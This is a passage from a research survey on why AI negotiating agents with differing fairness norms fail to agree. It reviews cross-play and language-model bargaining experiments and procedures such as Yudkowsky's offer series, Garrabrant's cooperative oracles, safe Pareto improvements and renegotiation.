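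A harder case would combine the two difficulties, such as payoffs of (9, 5) and (6, 7). The first option has the larger total and is better for player 1, while the second is more equal and is better for player 2. Each player would then have both a selfish and a principled reason to prefer a different option from the other player, as A and B do on the cluster. Isoni and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no experiment on games of this kind, except a few in which other features of the payoffs could have influenced the choice. *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining* also says there has been very little research on which agreements stand out when equality and efficiency conflict, even though such situations seem common wherever people cannot freely pay each other.

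## Evidence from artificial agents

Researchers can set each artificial agent's idea of fairness, keep the game and the information the same, and count how often bargaining breaks down. Stastny and colleagues did this in 2021 with small neural networks. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use language models, which can argue and make concessions, but most vary how greedy or fair-minded the agents are, or what they know, not which principle of fairness they follow.

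### Training apart, then pairing

Stastny and colleagues trained agents to play in pairs (self-play), then matched some of them with agents from other training runs (cross-play). Cross-play imitates a negotiation between agents that two companies built separately. An agent that does well in self-play and badly in cross-play has learned a way of cooperating that only works with agents that learned the same one.

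The experiments used two learning methods. In the first, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent estimates at each step how changing its own behaviour would affect what the other agent learns next. It uses this estimate to steer the other agent's learning to its own benefit. LOLA does not specify which outcome is fair.

In the second method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the designer chooses a welfare function. Training produces a cooperative policy that maximises this function and a punishment policy that minimises the other player's reward. The agent cooperates until it detects that the other player has gained by departing from the cooperative policy, then punishes that player for a calculated period. Some agents had a utilitarian welfare function and others an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty from the total payoff when one player has recently earned more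 than the other.

Two of the four games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid and earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. The players cooperate by each collecting only coins of their own colour.

The other two games are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is the repeated concert game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). The other is a modified Coin Game in which two coins appear at once. The players can collect the "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement coin". The players earn the highest total payoff by always taking the cooperation coin, but an inequity-averse pair will sometimes let the player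 who gains less from it take a disagreement coin instead.

Because the payoffs differ between games, the researchers used a normalised score. For each welfare function w, they calculated

(w of the actual outcome − w of failure) / (w of the best outcome − w of failure)

and took whichever result was higher. In the concert game, agents who always meet at Bach score 1 because they reach the highest possible total. Agents who always meet at Stravinsky also score 1, provided the penalty for inequality is large enough to make (2, 2) the best outcome by the inequity-averse standard. Agents who always miss each other score 0. The score therefore favours neither norm, and a low value means that the agents did badly by both.

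In the two games with one cooperative outcome, agents from different training runs usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, agents trained separately with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those trained separately with different welfare functions did much worse. LOLA agents also had trouble coordinating in the concert game, even without being given a norm. Some training runs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, so agents from different runs failed to meet.

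### Why the roles mattered

The modified Coin Game gave the most striking result. The table shows the cross-play scores of tit-for-tat agents.

| Player in one role | Other player utilitarian | Other player inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The same two norms produced near-total failure in one role assignment and almost full cooperation in the other. Stastny and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it may follow from the rules of the game. When the player who gains more from the cooperation coin is utilitarian, the other player is inequity-averse and sometimes takes a disagreement coin to even out the payoffs. The utilitarian's cooperative policy never allows this, so the utilitarian punishes it. When the norms are swapped, the player who gains less is utilitarian and never takes the disagreement coin, so its partner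 has nothing to punish, though it would have tolerated the other player taking that coin.

The same thing happened on the cluster, where two principles clashed under one role assignment but only left units unclaimed when the roles were swapped. In the concert game, mismatched principles lead to failure under either role assignment.

The agents punished players who followed a different norm because the agents' test for cheating cannot detect a difference in norms. It compares what the other player gained with what that player would have gained under the agent's own cooperative policy. The test therefore gives the same result whether a player takes a disagreement coin out of greed or to reduce inequality. In the concert game, the test detects no cheating because nobody gains by going to the other concert.

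These results come close to a counterfactual test of whether mismatched norms caused the breakdown. The tit-for-tat agents knew each other's rewards, so private information about payoffs did not cause it. They could not sign contracts, but neither could the pairs with matching norms, which scored 0.82 and 0.95. Changing either agent's norm to match the other's would have restored most of the lost cooperation.

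The experiment still does not show how often such failures would occur. The researchers chose two norms they knew would conflict, used small games, and gave the agents no way to discuss the problem. They also discarded some training runs, including concert game runs in which utilitarian training had led to the egalitarian outcome. They assigned norms to LOLA agents after training, based on the agents' behavior. In the modified Coin Game, nearly all of these agents were roughly egalitarian, and the few labelled utilitarian were only slightly different. Pairing the two groups caused little additional failure, which suggests that small differences between norms may do little harm.

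Later work on cross-play has mostly addressed cooperation between teammates rather than bargaining. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses a table of cross-play results to identify incompatible conventions, but it measures only the agents' joint return, which suits teammates because they do not care how the return is divided.

### Language models bargaining over road space

In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, negotiate over shares of a road, one representing autonomous vehicles and the other human-driven vehicles. Some agents had instructions to be fair and others to be aggressive. In each round, both agents claimed a share, and they had a deal if the claims added up to no more than the whole road. The agents had five rounds, and each round of delay reduced the value of a deal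 by 10%.

The agents reached a deal in 750 of 1,080 trials, or 69.4%. A companion paper, *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), examines in more detail some of the conditions, which had 135 trials each. The design and figures match, so the two papers evidently describe the same trials and count as one piece of evidence. In half of the trials, the agents also received information about traffic safety, including that human drivers need more space between vehicles.

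| Which agent was told to be fair | Deals with safety information | Deals without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.9% | 29.6% |
| Human-driven vehicles only | 54.8% | 70.4% |
| Autonomous vehicles only | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| Both | 99.3% | 100% |

An aggressive agent had to get as much of the road as possible, and a fair-minded one had to seek a division that was "fair to both" sides, but the instructions did not mention any principle of division. The experiment therefore varies how much the agents care about fairness, but not what they think fairness requires.

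The second row comes closest to a change of principle. With the safety information, the fair-minded agent for human drivers argued that its side needed more room, and agreement was 16 percentage points lower. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent had begun to interpret fairness as meeting each side's safety needs. But its opponent was aggressive, so this was not a clash between two ideas of fairness.

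When both agents were fair-minded, they could disagree about what was fair and still reach a deal. In one trial, autonomous vehicles had twice the density of human-driven ones. The agent for the autonomous vehicles cited this and claimed 70% of the road, while the other agent cited safety and claimed 40%. These claims added up to more than the whole road, but both agents then lowered them and agreed in the third round.

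The trials with equal traffic densities also suggest that clashing norms were not the main cause of failure. Impartial principles usually support the same deal when the parties are in similar positions, so if clashing norms were the main cause, these trials should have had the highest deal rate. They had the lowest, at 57.5%, compared with 73.3% when human-driven vehicles were denser and 68.5% when autonomous vehicles were. Among aggressive agents with safety information, only 1 of 15 equal-density trials ended in a deal.

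The failures look more like mutual stubbornness. In all 330 of them, at least one agent responded to pressure or dismissal by raising its claim, which happened in only 2.7% of the successful trials. But failed trials ran for more rounds, so agents had more chances to do this. Agents also lost less by failing to agree than they did on the cluster. When they failed to agree, the rules divided the road in proportion to traffic density, and each side's share kept about 66% of its value.

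Fair-mindedness also had a drawback. When both agents were fair-minded and had the safety information, 27% of their deals left at least a fifth of the road unclaimed, compared with only 1 of the 43 deals between aggressive agents.

### What happens when agents know each other's payoffs

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on why two informed parties fail to agree. The study tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and varied only what the agents knew about each other. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own gain.

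In one game, a seller and a buyer took turns proposing a price. In one condition, they knew only whether some price would benefit both. In the other, they knew the seller's exact cost and what the good was worth to the buyer. Knowing the exact values often made deals more frequent but less even. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% to 93.3%. Its average score for how evenly deals divided the gains fell from 0.84 to 0.24, on a scale where an equal division scores 1 and a 95–5 division scores about 0.19.

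When only one offer and one reply were possible, GPT-5.1 sellers that made the offer got 97.3% of the gains in completed deals, while sellers that replied to an offer got 0.4%. Unlike many people in the ultimatum game, the models did not insist on a fair share and accepted offers that left them almost nothing, as a purely self-interested agent would. This may only show that they followed their instructions.

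Full information had the opposite effect in an auction where three buyers and three sellers simultaneously named one price each. A buyer and a seller could trade only if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the participants ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact values. For Grok 4.7, the figure fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. With exact values, sellers on all ten models asked for larger profits, and buyers on nine of the ten offered less relative to what the good was worth to them, so many profitable trades failed.

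This setup is close to the Nash demand game. Each agent knew the payoffs, and so how much it could try to get, but not how much the other side would demand. Hard bargaining and wrong guesses about the other side's demand were enough to cause breakdown, even without fairness norms.

The agents sometimes appealed to fairness. In a trading game, a GPT-5.1 agent described a counteroffer as "more balanced" although it raised the agent's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more even deal. An observer who took such language at face value would overestimate how often agents disagree about principles.

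### Pairing models from different developers

If each developer's models held firmly to a different fairness norm, negotiations between models from different developers should break down more often than those between models from the same developer. Liang and Xu tested cross-developer pairs in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), using GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google and Qwen3-Max from Alibaba. The agents acted as buyers and sellers in a supply chain, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal.

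Models from different developers bargained differently. Gemini divided the gains almost equally when it negotiated with itself, but got 66.7% of them as a buyer against the other models. Qwen got 27.3% as a seller. These differences affected who gained more but did not prevent agreement. A model that accepts 27.3% either has no firm standard for a fair share or does not insist on it.

Erdogan and colleagues also mixed models from different developers. In the auction, all six combinations did worse with full information, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. Pairs of the same model also showed this general pattern, so differences between developers are not needed to explain it.

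Agents also tend to reach poor deals more often than they fail to agree. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which covers 160 negotiation tasks, agents reached agreement easily, but only about 8% of outcomes for Claude and GPT-5.4 were both efficient and reasonably even.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with language models and with Bayesian agents, programs that calculate the most profitable offer from their beliefs about the others. Groups of three traded coloured chips whose values were partly private. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, often offered more chips than they asked for, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and were often rejected, but still earned the most. In the version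 with three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o achieved 62%.

Similar totals therefore came from quite different trading habits. But people traded only with people, and each kind of agent only with its own kind, so the study did not test what happens when negotiators with different habits trade with each other. A person who considers one-for-one trades fair might refuse most of what a Bayesian agent proposes. Qian and colleagues say it is unclear whether human fairness norms would persist when people negotiate with others who do not share them.

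Some breakdowns are unrelated to the agents' goals. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), simulated negotiations between models using their built-in reasoning ended without agreement in all 135 runs. Turning the reasoning on or off made no difference. When a ledger was added and the rules were otherwise unchanged, 141 of 180 runs reached a negotiated ending. An experimenter who had given each agent different principles in the setup without the ledger could easily have blamed those principles for the breakdowns.

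Temperament is another possible cause of breakdown, since a headstrong agent may refuse a deal without holding any principle about how to divide things. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) varied the language and personality of agents negotiating over items such as cars and furniture, and one of the personas was "headstrong". An agent walked away in 118 of the 430 runs.

### Default fairness norms

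Two companies might also deploy models without choosing a fairness norm. Whether the models clash then depends on their default norms, and the evidence about those is mixed.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) finds that many models favour efficiency when asked to distribute resources among other people. Persuasion made the models' allocations more equal but somewhat less efficient, and most models still left considerable inequality even after the strongest persuasion. In Hosseini and Khanna's *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), people and models differed mainly over equitability, which resembles the egalitarian principle and requires everyone to value their own share equally. The models chose an equitable allocation only when it also left nobody preferring someone else's share. GPT-4o came closest to human choices, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5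 Sonnet were inconsistent. These models are old, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

In negotiations, models seem to favour equal amounts more. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* found that models tended to request equal amounts. This tendency was strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and weakest in GPT-5 Mini, but the difference was small. The same model may therefore favour the highest total when it allocates resources to others and equal amounts when it bargains.

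Evidence suggests that agents' fairness norms partly converge across languages. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), groups of agents discussed principles of distributive justice in English, Mandarin or Spanish. The same principle was most popular in all three languages, and the groups agreed more closely than human groups had. Spanish-speaking agents started with more varied views and kept more of that variety. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) had models play the ultimatum game in English and three Indian languages. In one version of the prompt, the second player's payoff in Gujarati differed significantly from its payoff in English and Hindi, but the first player's payoff did not differ significantly between any two languages.

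These results may not predict bargaining behaviour well, for two reasons. First, in most of them the model divides things among others, with no share of its own at stake. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) criticises earlier research for this and gives the model a share. Second, models may not act on the preferences they express. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions and used these estimates to predict how they would play the final round of several games. Every model took more for itself than predicted.

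Agents may also abandon a default fairness norm when their valuations differ widely. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents behaved symmetrically when they valued the outcome similarly, but switched abruptly to maximising their own payoffs once the gap between their valuations became large enough. Fairness principles prescribe different outcomes only when the parties are asymmetric, so agents like these might abandon fairness at about the point where they would have begun to disagree about it.

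Given these findings, two unmodified models seem fairly unlikely to clash persistently over fairness. The risk is probably greater when owners train or instruct their agents to follow a particular fairness standard, but the language-model experiments have hardly tested this.

### The missing experiment

The closest attempt to give language models different principles is *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), a study of 600 debates about hospital triage in which two agents discussed how to divide scarce resources among eight patients. One agent received documents on one of six ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism. The other had no assigned framework or was told to discriminate against certain groups, so two agents with assigned frameworks never faced each other. There was also no disagreement point, because each agent submitted a final allocation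 after three rounds and lost nothing if the two allocations differed.

The study also shows that giving a model a principle to read does not ensure that it will follow that principle. Agents with utilitarian documents scored 5.17 on expected survival, the measure meant to capture utilitarian success. Agents with documents on prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the disadvantaged, scored 5.54. Agents with egalitarian documents produced about twice as much inequality as agents with documents on the ethics of care.

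The table compares the main experiments by what they varied.

| Study | What varied | Payoffs known to both sides | Could talks fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stastny and colleagues | Principle of each agent | Yes | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Greed or fair-mindedness, safety information | Yes | Yes, with a fallback division |
| Erdogan and colleagues | Information, model | In some conditions | Yes |
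| Liang and Xu | Developer | No | Yes, but none did |
| Qian and colleagues | People, language models or Bayesian agents | No | Yes, for each offer |
| Chaki and colleagues | Principle of one agent | Not applicable | No |

No language-model study appears to have given two agents different principles from each other, told them both all the payoffs, and penalized them for failing to agree. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a planned experiment that researchers could adapt. Two agents divide 100 units of good X and 100 units of good Y. The first agent values X at 2 per unit and Y at 1, and the second has the opposite values. Splitting both goods equally gives a total value of 300, while giving each agent all of the good it prefers gives 400. But this efficient division also gives both agents the same value, 200, so all four principles recommend it.

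The utilitarian and egalitarian principles would conflict if the first agent instead valued X at 4. A utilitarian would still give that agent all of X, for payoffs of 400 and 200. An egalitarian would transfer 40 units of X to the second agent, so that both got 240. The first agent would therefore do better under the utilitarian principle and the second under the egalitarian one.

Researchers could use the cluster to test all four principles in the same way. They would train four versions of one model, each on a different principle, and check that each version named the division its principle requires in both roles. They would then run all 16 pairings with enforceable contracts, free communication and nothing for either side if talks failed. If clashing norms cause breakdown, failures should occur mostly in the six pairings whose combined demands exceed what is available, and should be more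 frequent as the excess grows from 4.9 units to 29.8.

Even that result might reflect the size of the demands and not the principles behind them. A control group should therefore demand the same numbers of units, under equally firm instructions that state no principle. If an agent that demands 66.7 units because of the Nash principle reaches agreement at least as often as one simply told to demand 66.7, the principle matters only because it sets the demand.

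In another condition, experimenters should truthfully tell one agent that its opponent will not concede. If the agent then concedes, the earlier failures came from wrong guesses about what the opponent would accept. If it still refuses, the cause is either a preference for fairness or a policy fixed in training. Repeating the experiment with unmodified models from several developers would show how often such clashes arise when experimenters don't create them.

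## Limiting losses when the parties keep different norms

A clash of fairness norms disappears if the parties agree on a single principle through bargaining, their developers build in the same one, or one system switches to the other's norm. When neither side changes, the parties can still limit their losses. Several procedures let them use at least part of the cluster while A still holds that its fair share is 66.7 units and B that its own is 45.8.

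In what follows, A holds the Nash principle and B holds the egalitarian one. With A's payoff listed first, A considers payoffs of (66.7, 46.2) fair, and B considers (54.2, 54.2) fair.

### Accepting an unfair deal without rewarding it

One reason for an agent to insist on its own fairness norm is that a reputation for accepting unfair offers will attract more of them. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* that an agent can avoid attracting such offers without refusing every unfair deal, as long as it ensures that the other side gains nothing by demanding too much.

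In his example, two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 8 if they never cooperate and 12 if they always do. The first program considers (12, 12) fair, while the second thinks this favours the first and considers (11, 13) fair. If the first program accepted (11, 13), other agents would have a reason to skew their ideas of fairness too. But it can safely accept (10, 11), because the second program then gets less than the 12 it would have had from an equal split. The second can accept for the same reason, since the first gets less than the 11 that the second considers fair for it, and both still get more than 8.

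The rule is that a party accepts less than its fair share by its own norm only if the other party also gets less than its fair share by that same norm. A can take less than 66.7 as long as B gets less than 46.2, and B can take less than 54.2 as long as A also gets less than 54.2. Any outcome that gives A slightly under 54.2 and B slightly under 46.2 satisfies both.

To find such an outcome, each agent prepares a descending series of offers. The first is the split the agent considers fair, and each later offer is worse for that agent and somewhat worse for the other side. Yudkowsky's illustration, with the proposer's payoff first, is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). With steps of the same size, and A's payoff listed first in both series, A's begins (66.7, 46.2), (64.7, 45.2), (62.7, 44.2) and B's begins (54.2, 54.2), (53.2, 52.2), (52.2, 50.2). The two series meet at about (44.7, 35.2). If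 each step reduced the other side's payoff by only 0.2 instead of 1, they would meet at about (53.2, 44.8).

A series doesn't help against a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but A can accept such an offer with a set probability. Suppose B offers only its egalitarian split. If A accepts with a probability just below 46.2/54.2, or 0.853, B expects slightly less than 46.2, so it would have done better to offer the Nash split. A also expects about 46.2, which is much better than it would get by refusing. This acceptance rule is a precise form of the Fair Policy. If A makes the offer instead, B accepts with a probability just below 0.812, so A expects about 54.2 and B about 37.5.

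Accepting at random wastes more than the series with small steps, because a refusal leaves the whole cluster idle. It also requires A to refuse a payoff of 54.2 about 15% of the time and receive nothing, and B must believe that A will do so.

Both methods work only if the other side bears the penalty. Yudkowsky gives the example of a seller who responds to an unfairly low price by selling a buyer only half as many paperclips. The buyer loses nothing if it can get the other half from another seller on the same terms. Similarly, idle units on the cluster don't discourage B from exaggerating if B can rent the same amount of compute elsewhere.

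### Giving each side what the other considers fair

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed removing the penalty. Each party states what it considers a fair outcome, then receives the payoff that the other considers fair for it. A gets a payoff of 54.2, as B's principle prescribes, and B gets 46.2, as A's prescribes. A uses 54.2 units and B uses 33.3, which leaves 12.5 idle, the amount by which their combined demands exceeded the units available. No procedure can give both parties more if neither may get more than the other considers fair.

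Neither party can raise its own payoff by exaggerating, because the other party's principle determines it. The main objection, from another commenter, is that exaggerating doesn't lower a party's own payoff either. If B claims that A deserves only 10, A gets 10 and B still gets 46.2, so B can punish A, or threaten to, without losing anything. The commenter imagines "pirates", agents who choose whatever is worst for the other side when their own payoff is the same either way. Against a pirate, even a tiny penalty for exaggeration makes a large difference.

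Yudkowsky replies that if most agents in a population are firm but a few will accept anything, exaggerating gains something from the few and, under Armstrong's version, loses nothing with the rest. Everybody then has a reason to exaggerate, and they destroy a great deal of value when they meet each other.

The table applies this to the cluster. The penalty is how much the other side loses for each point the proposer gives up. In the third column, B pretends its fair share is 60 units, which would mean payoffs of (40, 62). The last column gives the proportion of agents in A's position who would have to accept any offer for B to gain from this pretence.

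| Penalty | Outcome if both are honest | Outcome if B claims 60 units | Exaggerating pays if pushovers exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Armstrong) | 54.2, 46.2 | 40, 46.2 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 53.2, 44.8 | 38.1, 43.3 | 16% |
| 0.5 (Yudkowsky's illustration) | 44.7, 35.2 | 20.6, 23.2 | 61% |

With a penalty of 0.1, for example, B loses 1.5 by exaggerating to a firm agent and gains 7.8 by exaggerating to a pushover. A steeper penalty deters exaggeration better but increases the losses from honest disagreement. The commenter who raised the objection concludes that penalties are the "training wheels" of cooperation. Agents that can read and trust each other's decision procedures could reduce the penalty towards zero and so approach Armstrong's outcome.

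### Garrabrant's formal version

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives a condition that guarantees two agents will find an outcome both accept, which neither of the previous proposals does. Each player has a "fair set" containing every outcome in which that player does not feel exploited, which may include outcomes in which the player exploits others. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in every player's fair set.

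This fails if the fair sets have no outcome in common, so Garrabrant restricts which sets count as fair. Whatever the other players do, a player must have at least one acceptable response, meaning one that leaves it unexploited. If two responses are acceptable, every mixture of them must be too. The acceptable responses also must not change abruptly as the others' behaviour changes. Formally, player i needs a function fᵢ with a closed graph that maps every combination of strategies r to a nonempty, convex set of player i's own strategies. Player i's fair set then consists of the combinations r in which its own strategy rᵢ belongs to fᵢ(r). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash used to prove that equilibria exist, implies that some combination belongs to every player's fair set.

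In Garrabrant's second example, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate with probabilities p and q. Their payoffs, which a follow-up post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series writes out, are

U₁ = 2q − p

U₂ = 2p − q

Full cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. But each player thinks that it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each also lowers what it will allow the other by 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. Player 1 therefore accepts an outcome only if

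U₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − U₁)

and player 2 applies the same rule with the payoffs reversed. At the best outcome that both accept, they have the same payoff u, which satisfies u = 0.69 + 0.1u. This gives u = 0.77, so both cooperate about 77% of the time. They lose almost a quarter of what full cooperation would have given them, but they keep the rest although each thinks the other's standard is unfair.

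The cluster meets Garrabrant's condition, because either agent can always block a deal by demanding everything. If A and B each reduce what they allow the other at a rate of 0.1, the best outcome they both accept is (53.2, 44.8), which is also where the two series with small steps met.

A third example shows how very loose standards can hurt the player who holds them. Player 2 considers any outcome fair if it cooperates, while player 1 objects only to getting less than player 2. Both then accept every outcome in which player 2 always cooperates, from (1, 1) to (2, −1), and all of these are Pareto-optimal. Garrabrant's procedure picks one arbitrarily, so it may pick (2, −1), which is worse for player 2 than if neither had cooperated.

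### Safe Pareto improvements

Unlike the procedures so far, which replace the agents' usual way of bargaining, a safe Pareto improvement keeps it and improves only the results. The idea grew out of work on threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2016 that an agent could adopt a "surrogate goal", something it did not previously care about, so that others would threaten that instead of what it really values. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, study a more general setting in which people send representatives to play a game for them. Even if the people don't know how their representatives will play, they can jointly change the representatives' instructions so that each person does better regardless.

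Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. The players commit in advance to act in the real game according to the result of a "token game", in which they write down moves that have no effect by themselves.

| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs through the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
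| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from a third move, Concede, which only player 2 can make. It gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it voluntarily, but if the token game ends with player 1 daring and player 2 swerving, player 2 concedes in the real game and player 1 pays 3 in return. If both dare in the token game, a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise.

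The token game changes every payoff v to 0.5v + 2.5. This halves the stakes, but daring is worthwhile at the same odds as before, so the players have no new reason to be more or less aggressive. They can therefore agree to the token game even if each is confident that the other would have swerved, whereas a player who expected the other to swerve would reject a coin toss to decide who dares.

This method cannot help A and B. It must rescale each agent's payoffs linearly without making any outcome worse. The Nash and egalitarian splits are both efficient, so their payoffs cannot change. A linear rescaling that leaves two of an agent's payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so a clash would still give (0, 0). The restriction is looser if the agents can pay each other, but A and B would then agree on 58 each anyway.

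The method also assumes that agents play the rescaled game as they would have played the original. This is reasonable for an agent that follows the Nash principle, which is scale invariant, but an egalitarian agent may choose differently when rescaling changes its payoff and the other side's by different amounts.

### Renegotiating after a clash

Renegotiation improves the outcome only when bargaining fails. DiGiovanni and colleagues study it for programs that can read each other's code. A program that renegotiates starts with the same demand it would make without renegotiation. If the demands clash and both programs can renegotiate, each announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead of the conflict. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the conflict goes ahead.

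Suppose a clash over the cluster leads the agents to sabotage each other's existing servers, which lowers A's payoff by 40 and B's by 10. Both agents still measure fair gains relative to leaving the cluster idle, so A demands 66.7 units and B demands 45.8, as before. Without renegotiation, they end up with payoffs of (−40, −10).

A can now offer to accept any outcome that gives B exactly 0 and gives A anything from 0 to 100. B can offer to accept any outcome that gives A exactly 0 and gives B anything from 0 to 80. The only outcome both offers allow is (0, 0), so they call off the sabotage and leave the cluster idle. A's offer gives B no reason to bargain harder, because B gets no more from it than from conceding the whole cluster. This is Yudkowsky's rule with the lowest possible standard of what the other side deserves.

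DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent is at least as well off if it adds such outcomes to its set. When all agents do so, no agent gets less than its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is what it would get by conceding fully. On the cluster this payoff is 0 for both agents, so the guarantee prevents sabotage but doesn't help agents whose clash only leaves the cluster idle.

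The guarantee is stronger when the most lopsided deals are unavailable. If the operator limited B to between 33.3 and 45.8 units, full concession would be worth 54.2 to A and 46.2 to B, and the guaranteed outcome would be the same as Armstrong's.

Renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this. From the guaranteed outcome, each agent can still hope that the other will give it everything it wants. An agent that is confident enough of this will reject anything less, even at the risk of getting no further improvement.

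The agents might argue over which replacement for conflict to adopt, as the rivals for the territory would have argued over the odds of a lottery. Announcing sets reduces this risk because the agents need only one outcome in common. They also need a rule for choosing from the overlap, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this is a pure coordination problem. An agent that dislikes the rule can get the same result as under a different rule by changing the set it announces.

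### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes each agent is certain that the other will not treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. It also assumes each is certain that the other will not withdraw offers in response to its adding the harmless outcomes described above. These beliefs are plausible because the other agent would seem to gain nothing by retaliating in these ways.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, identifies weaknesses in this argument. The published algorithm offers its fallback to any counterpart that uses the same kind of program, even one that bargains more aggressively, so a counterpart has little to lose by bargaining that way. The likely fix is to withhold the fallback from such counterparts, but DiGiovanni has not yet formally confirmed that this works. Agents might also react to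 crude information, such as whether a counterpart renegotiates at all, instead of examining how it would behave in each case.

The proof also assumes that the agents choose their programs independently and can verify each other's commitments, including what a program would have done if the other side had committed to something else. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on a weaker kind of commitment, whose breach others can detect afterwards.

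### Why a party might opt out

A procedure that always gives a better outcome than conflict can still be unattractive if it makes conflict more likely. DiGiovanni raises this objection to Yudkowsky's procedure in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. Suppose one AI system is confident that the other will back down. If both join a procedure that makes conflict less harmful, the other has less to fear from conflict and may demand more. The first system might therefore refuse to join.

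Suppose B thinks A would concede 90% of the time if a clash meant (0, 0), so B expects 48.7 from insisting. Someone then proposes that a clash should instead lead to Armstrong's outcome, (54.2, 46.2). If A still conceded 90% of the time, B would expect 53.4 and should accept. But A now gets 54.2 whether it concedes or clashes, so it has no reason to concede. If it never concedes, B gets 46.2 and would have done better by refusing. B gains from accepting only if A still concedes at least 32% of the time.

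A can commit to demand no more if B joins than if B stays out. DiGiovanni calls this property participation independence. Joining then cannot weaken B's bargaining position, and B also loses less in any clash that still occurs. The commitment is hard to prove because B has to verify how A would have behaved in a situation that never arises, perhaps after a long period in which many other things influenced A's decisions.

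Participation independence may also be too weak. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart participates, but only because it chose that figure expecting the counterpart to participate. If it had known that the counterpart would not, it would have demanded 50%. A stricter requirement, which DiGiovanni calls foreknowledge independence, is that the agent must make the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not participate. Researchers disagree about whether this requirement is necessary.

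An agent that derives its demand from a sincere fairness norm has no reason to demand more when a clash becomes less harmful, provided its baseline stays the same. If A measured its gains from the expected result of failure, the threat of sabotage would lower its demand to 58.7 units, and B's agreement to call off the sabotage would raise it to 66.7. A and B therefore need to agree on a baseline before they agree to renegotiate, though they need not agree on which principle is right.

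### What full information does not supply

A and B already know each other's payoffs and principles. Each procedure requires something more.

| Procedure | What it requires beyond full information |
|---|---|
| Descending offers | Both agents use it, and each will accept breakdown if the two series never meet |
| Accepting with a set probability | The other side believes that the agent will carry out costly refusals |
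| Armstrong's version | Both agents use it, and neither harms the other when doing so is free |
| Garrabrant's version | Each agent always has an acceptable response, and there is a way to choose among several best outcomes |
| Token games | Binding joint commitments, and confidence that both agents will play the new game like the old one |
| Renegotiation | Programs that others can read, confidence that nobody will punish willingness to renegotiate, and proof that it does not raise demands |

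Agents also need to have the procedure available when they meet, and a system trained to follow a rigid policy may not have it. Developers could also rule out some of these methods by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a prudent-sounding rule that an AI system may never change its values without human approval, which would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal during a war that had left no one to give approval. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test current models for commitments and reasoning that would rule out safe Pareto improvements.

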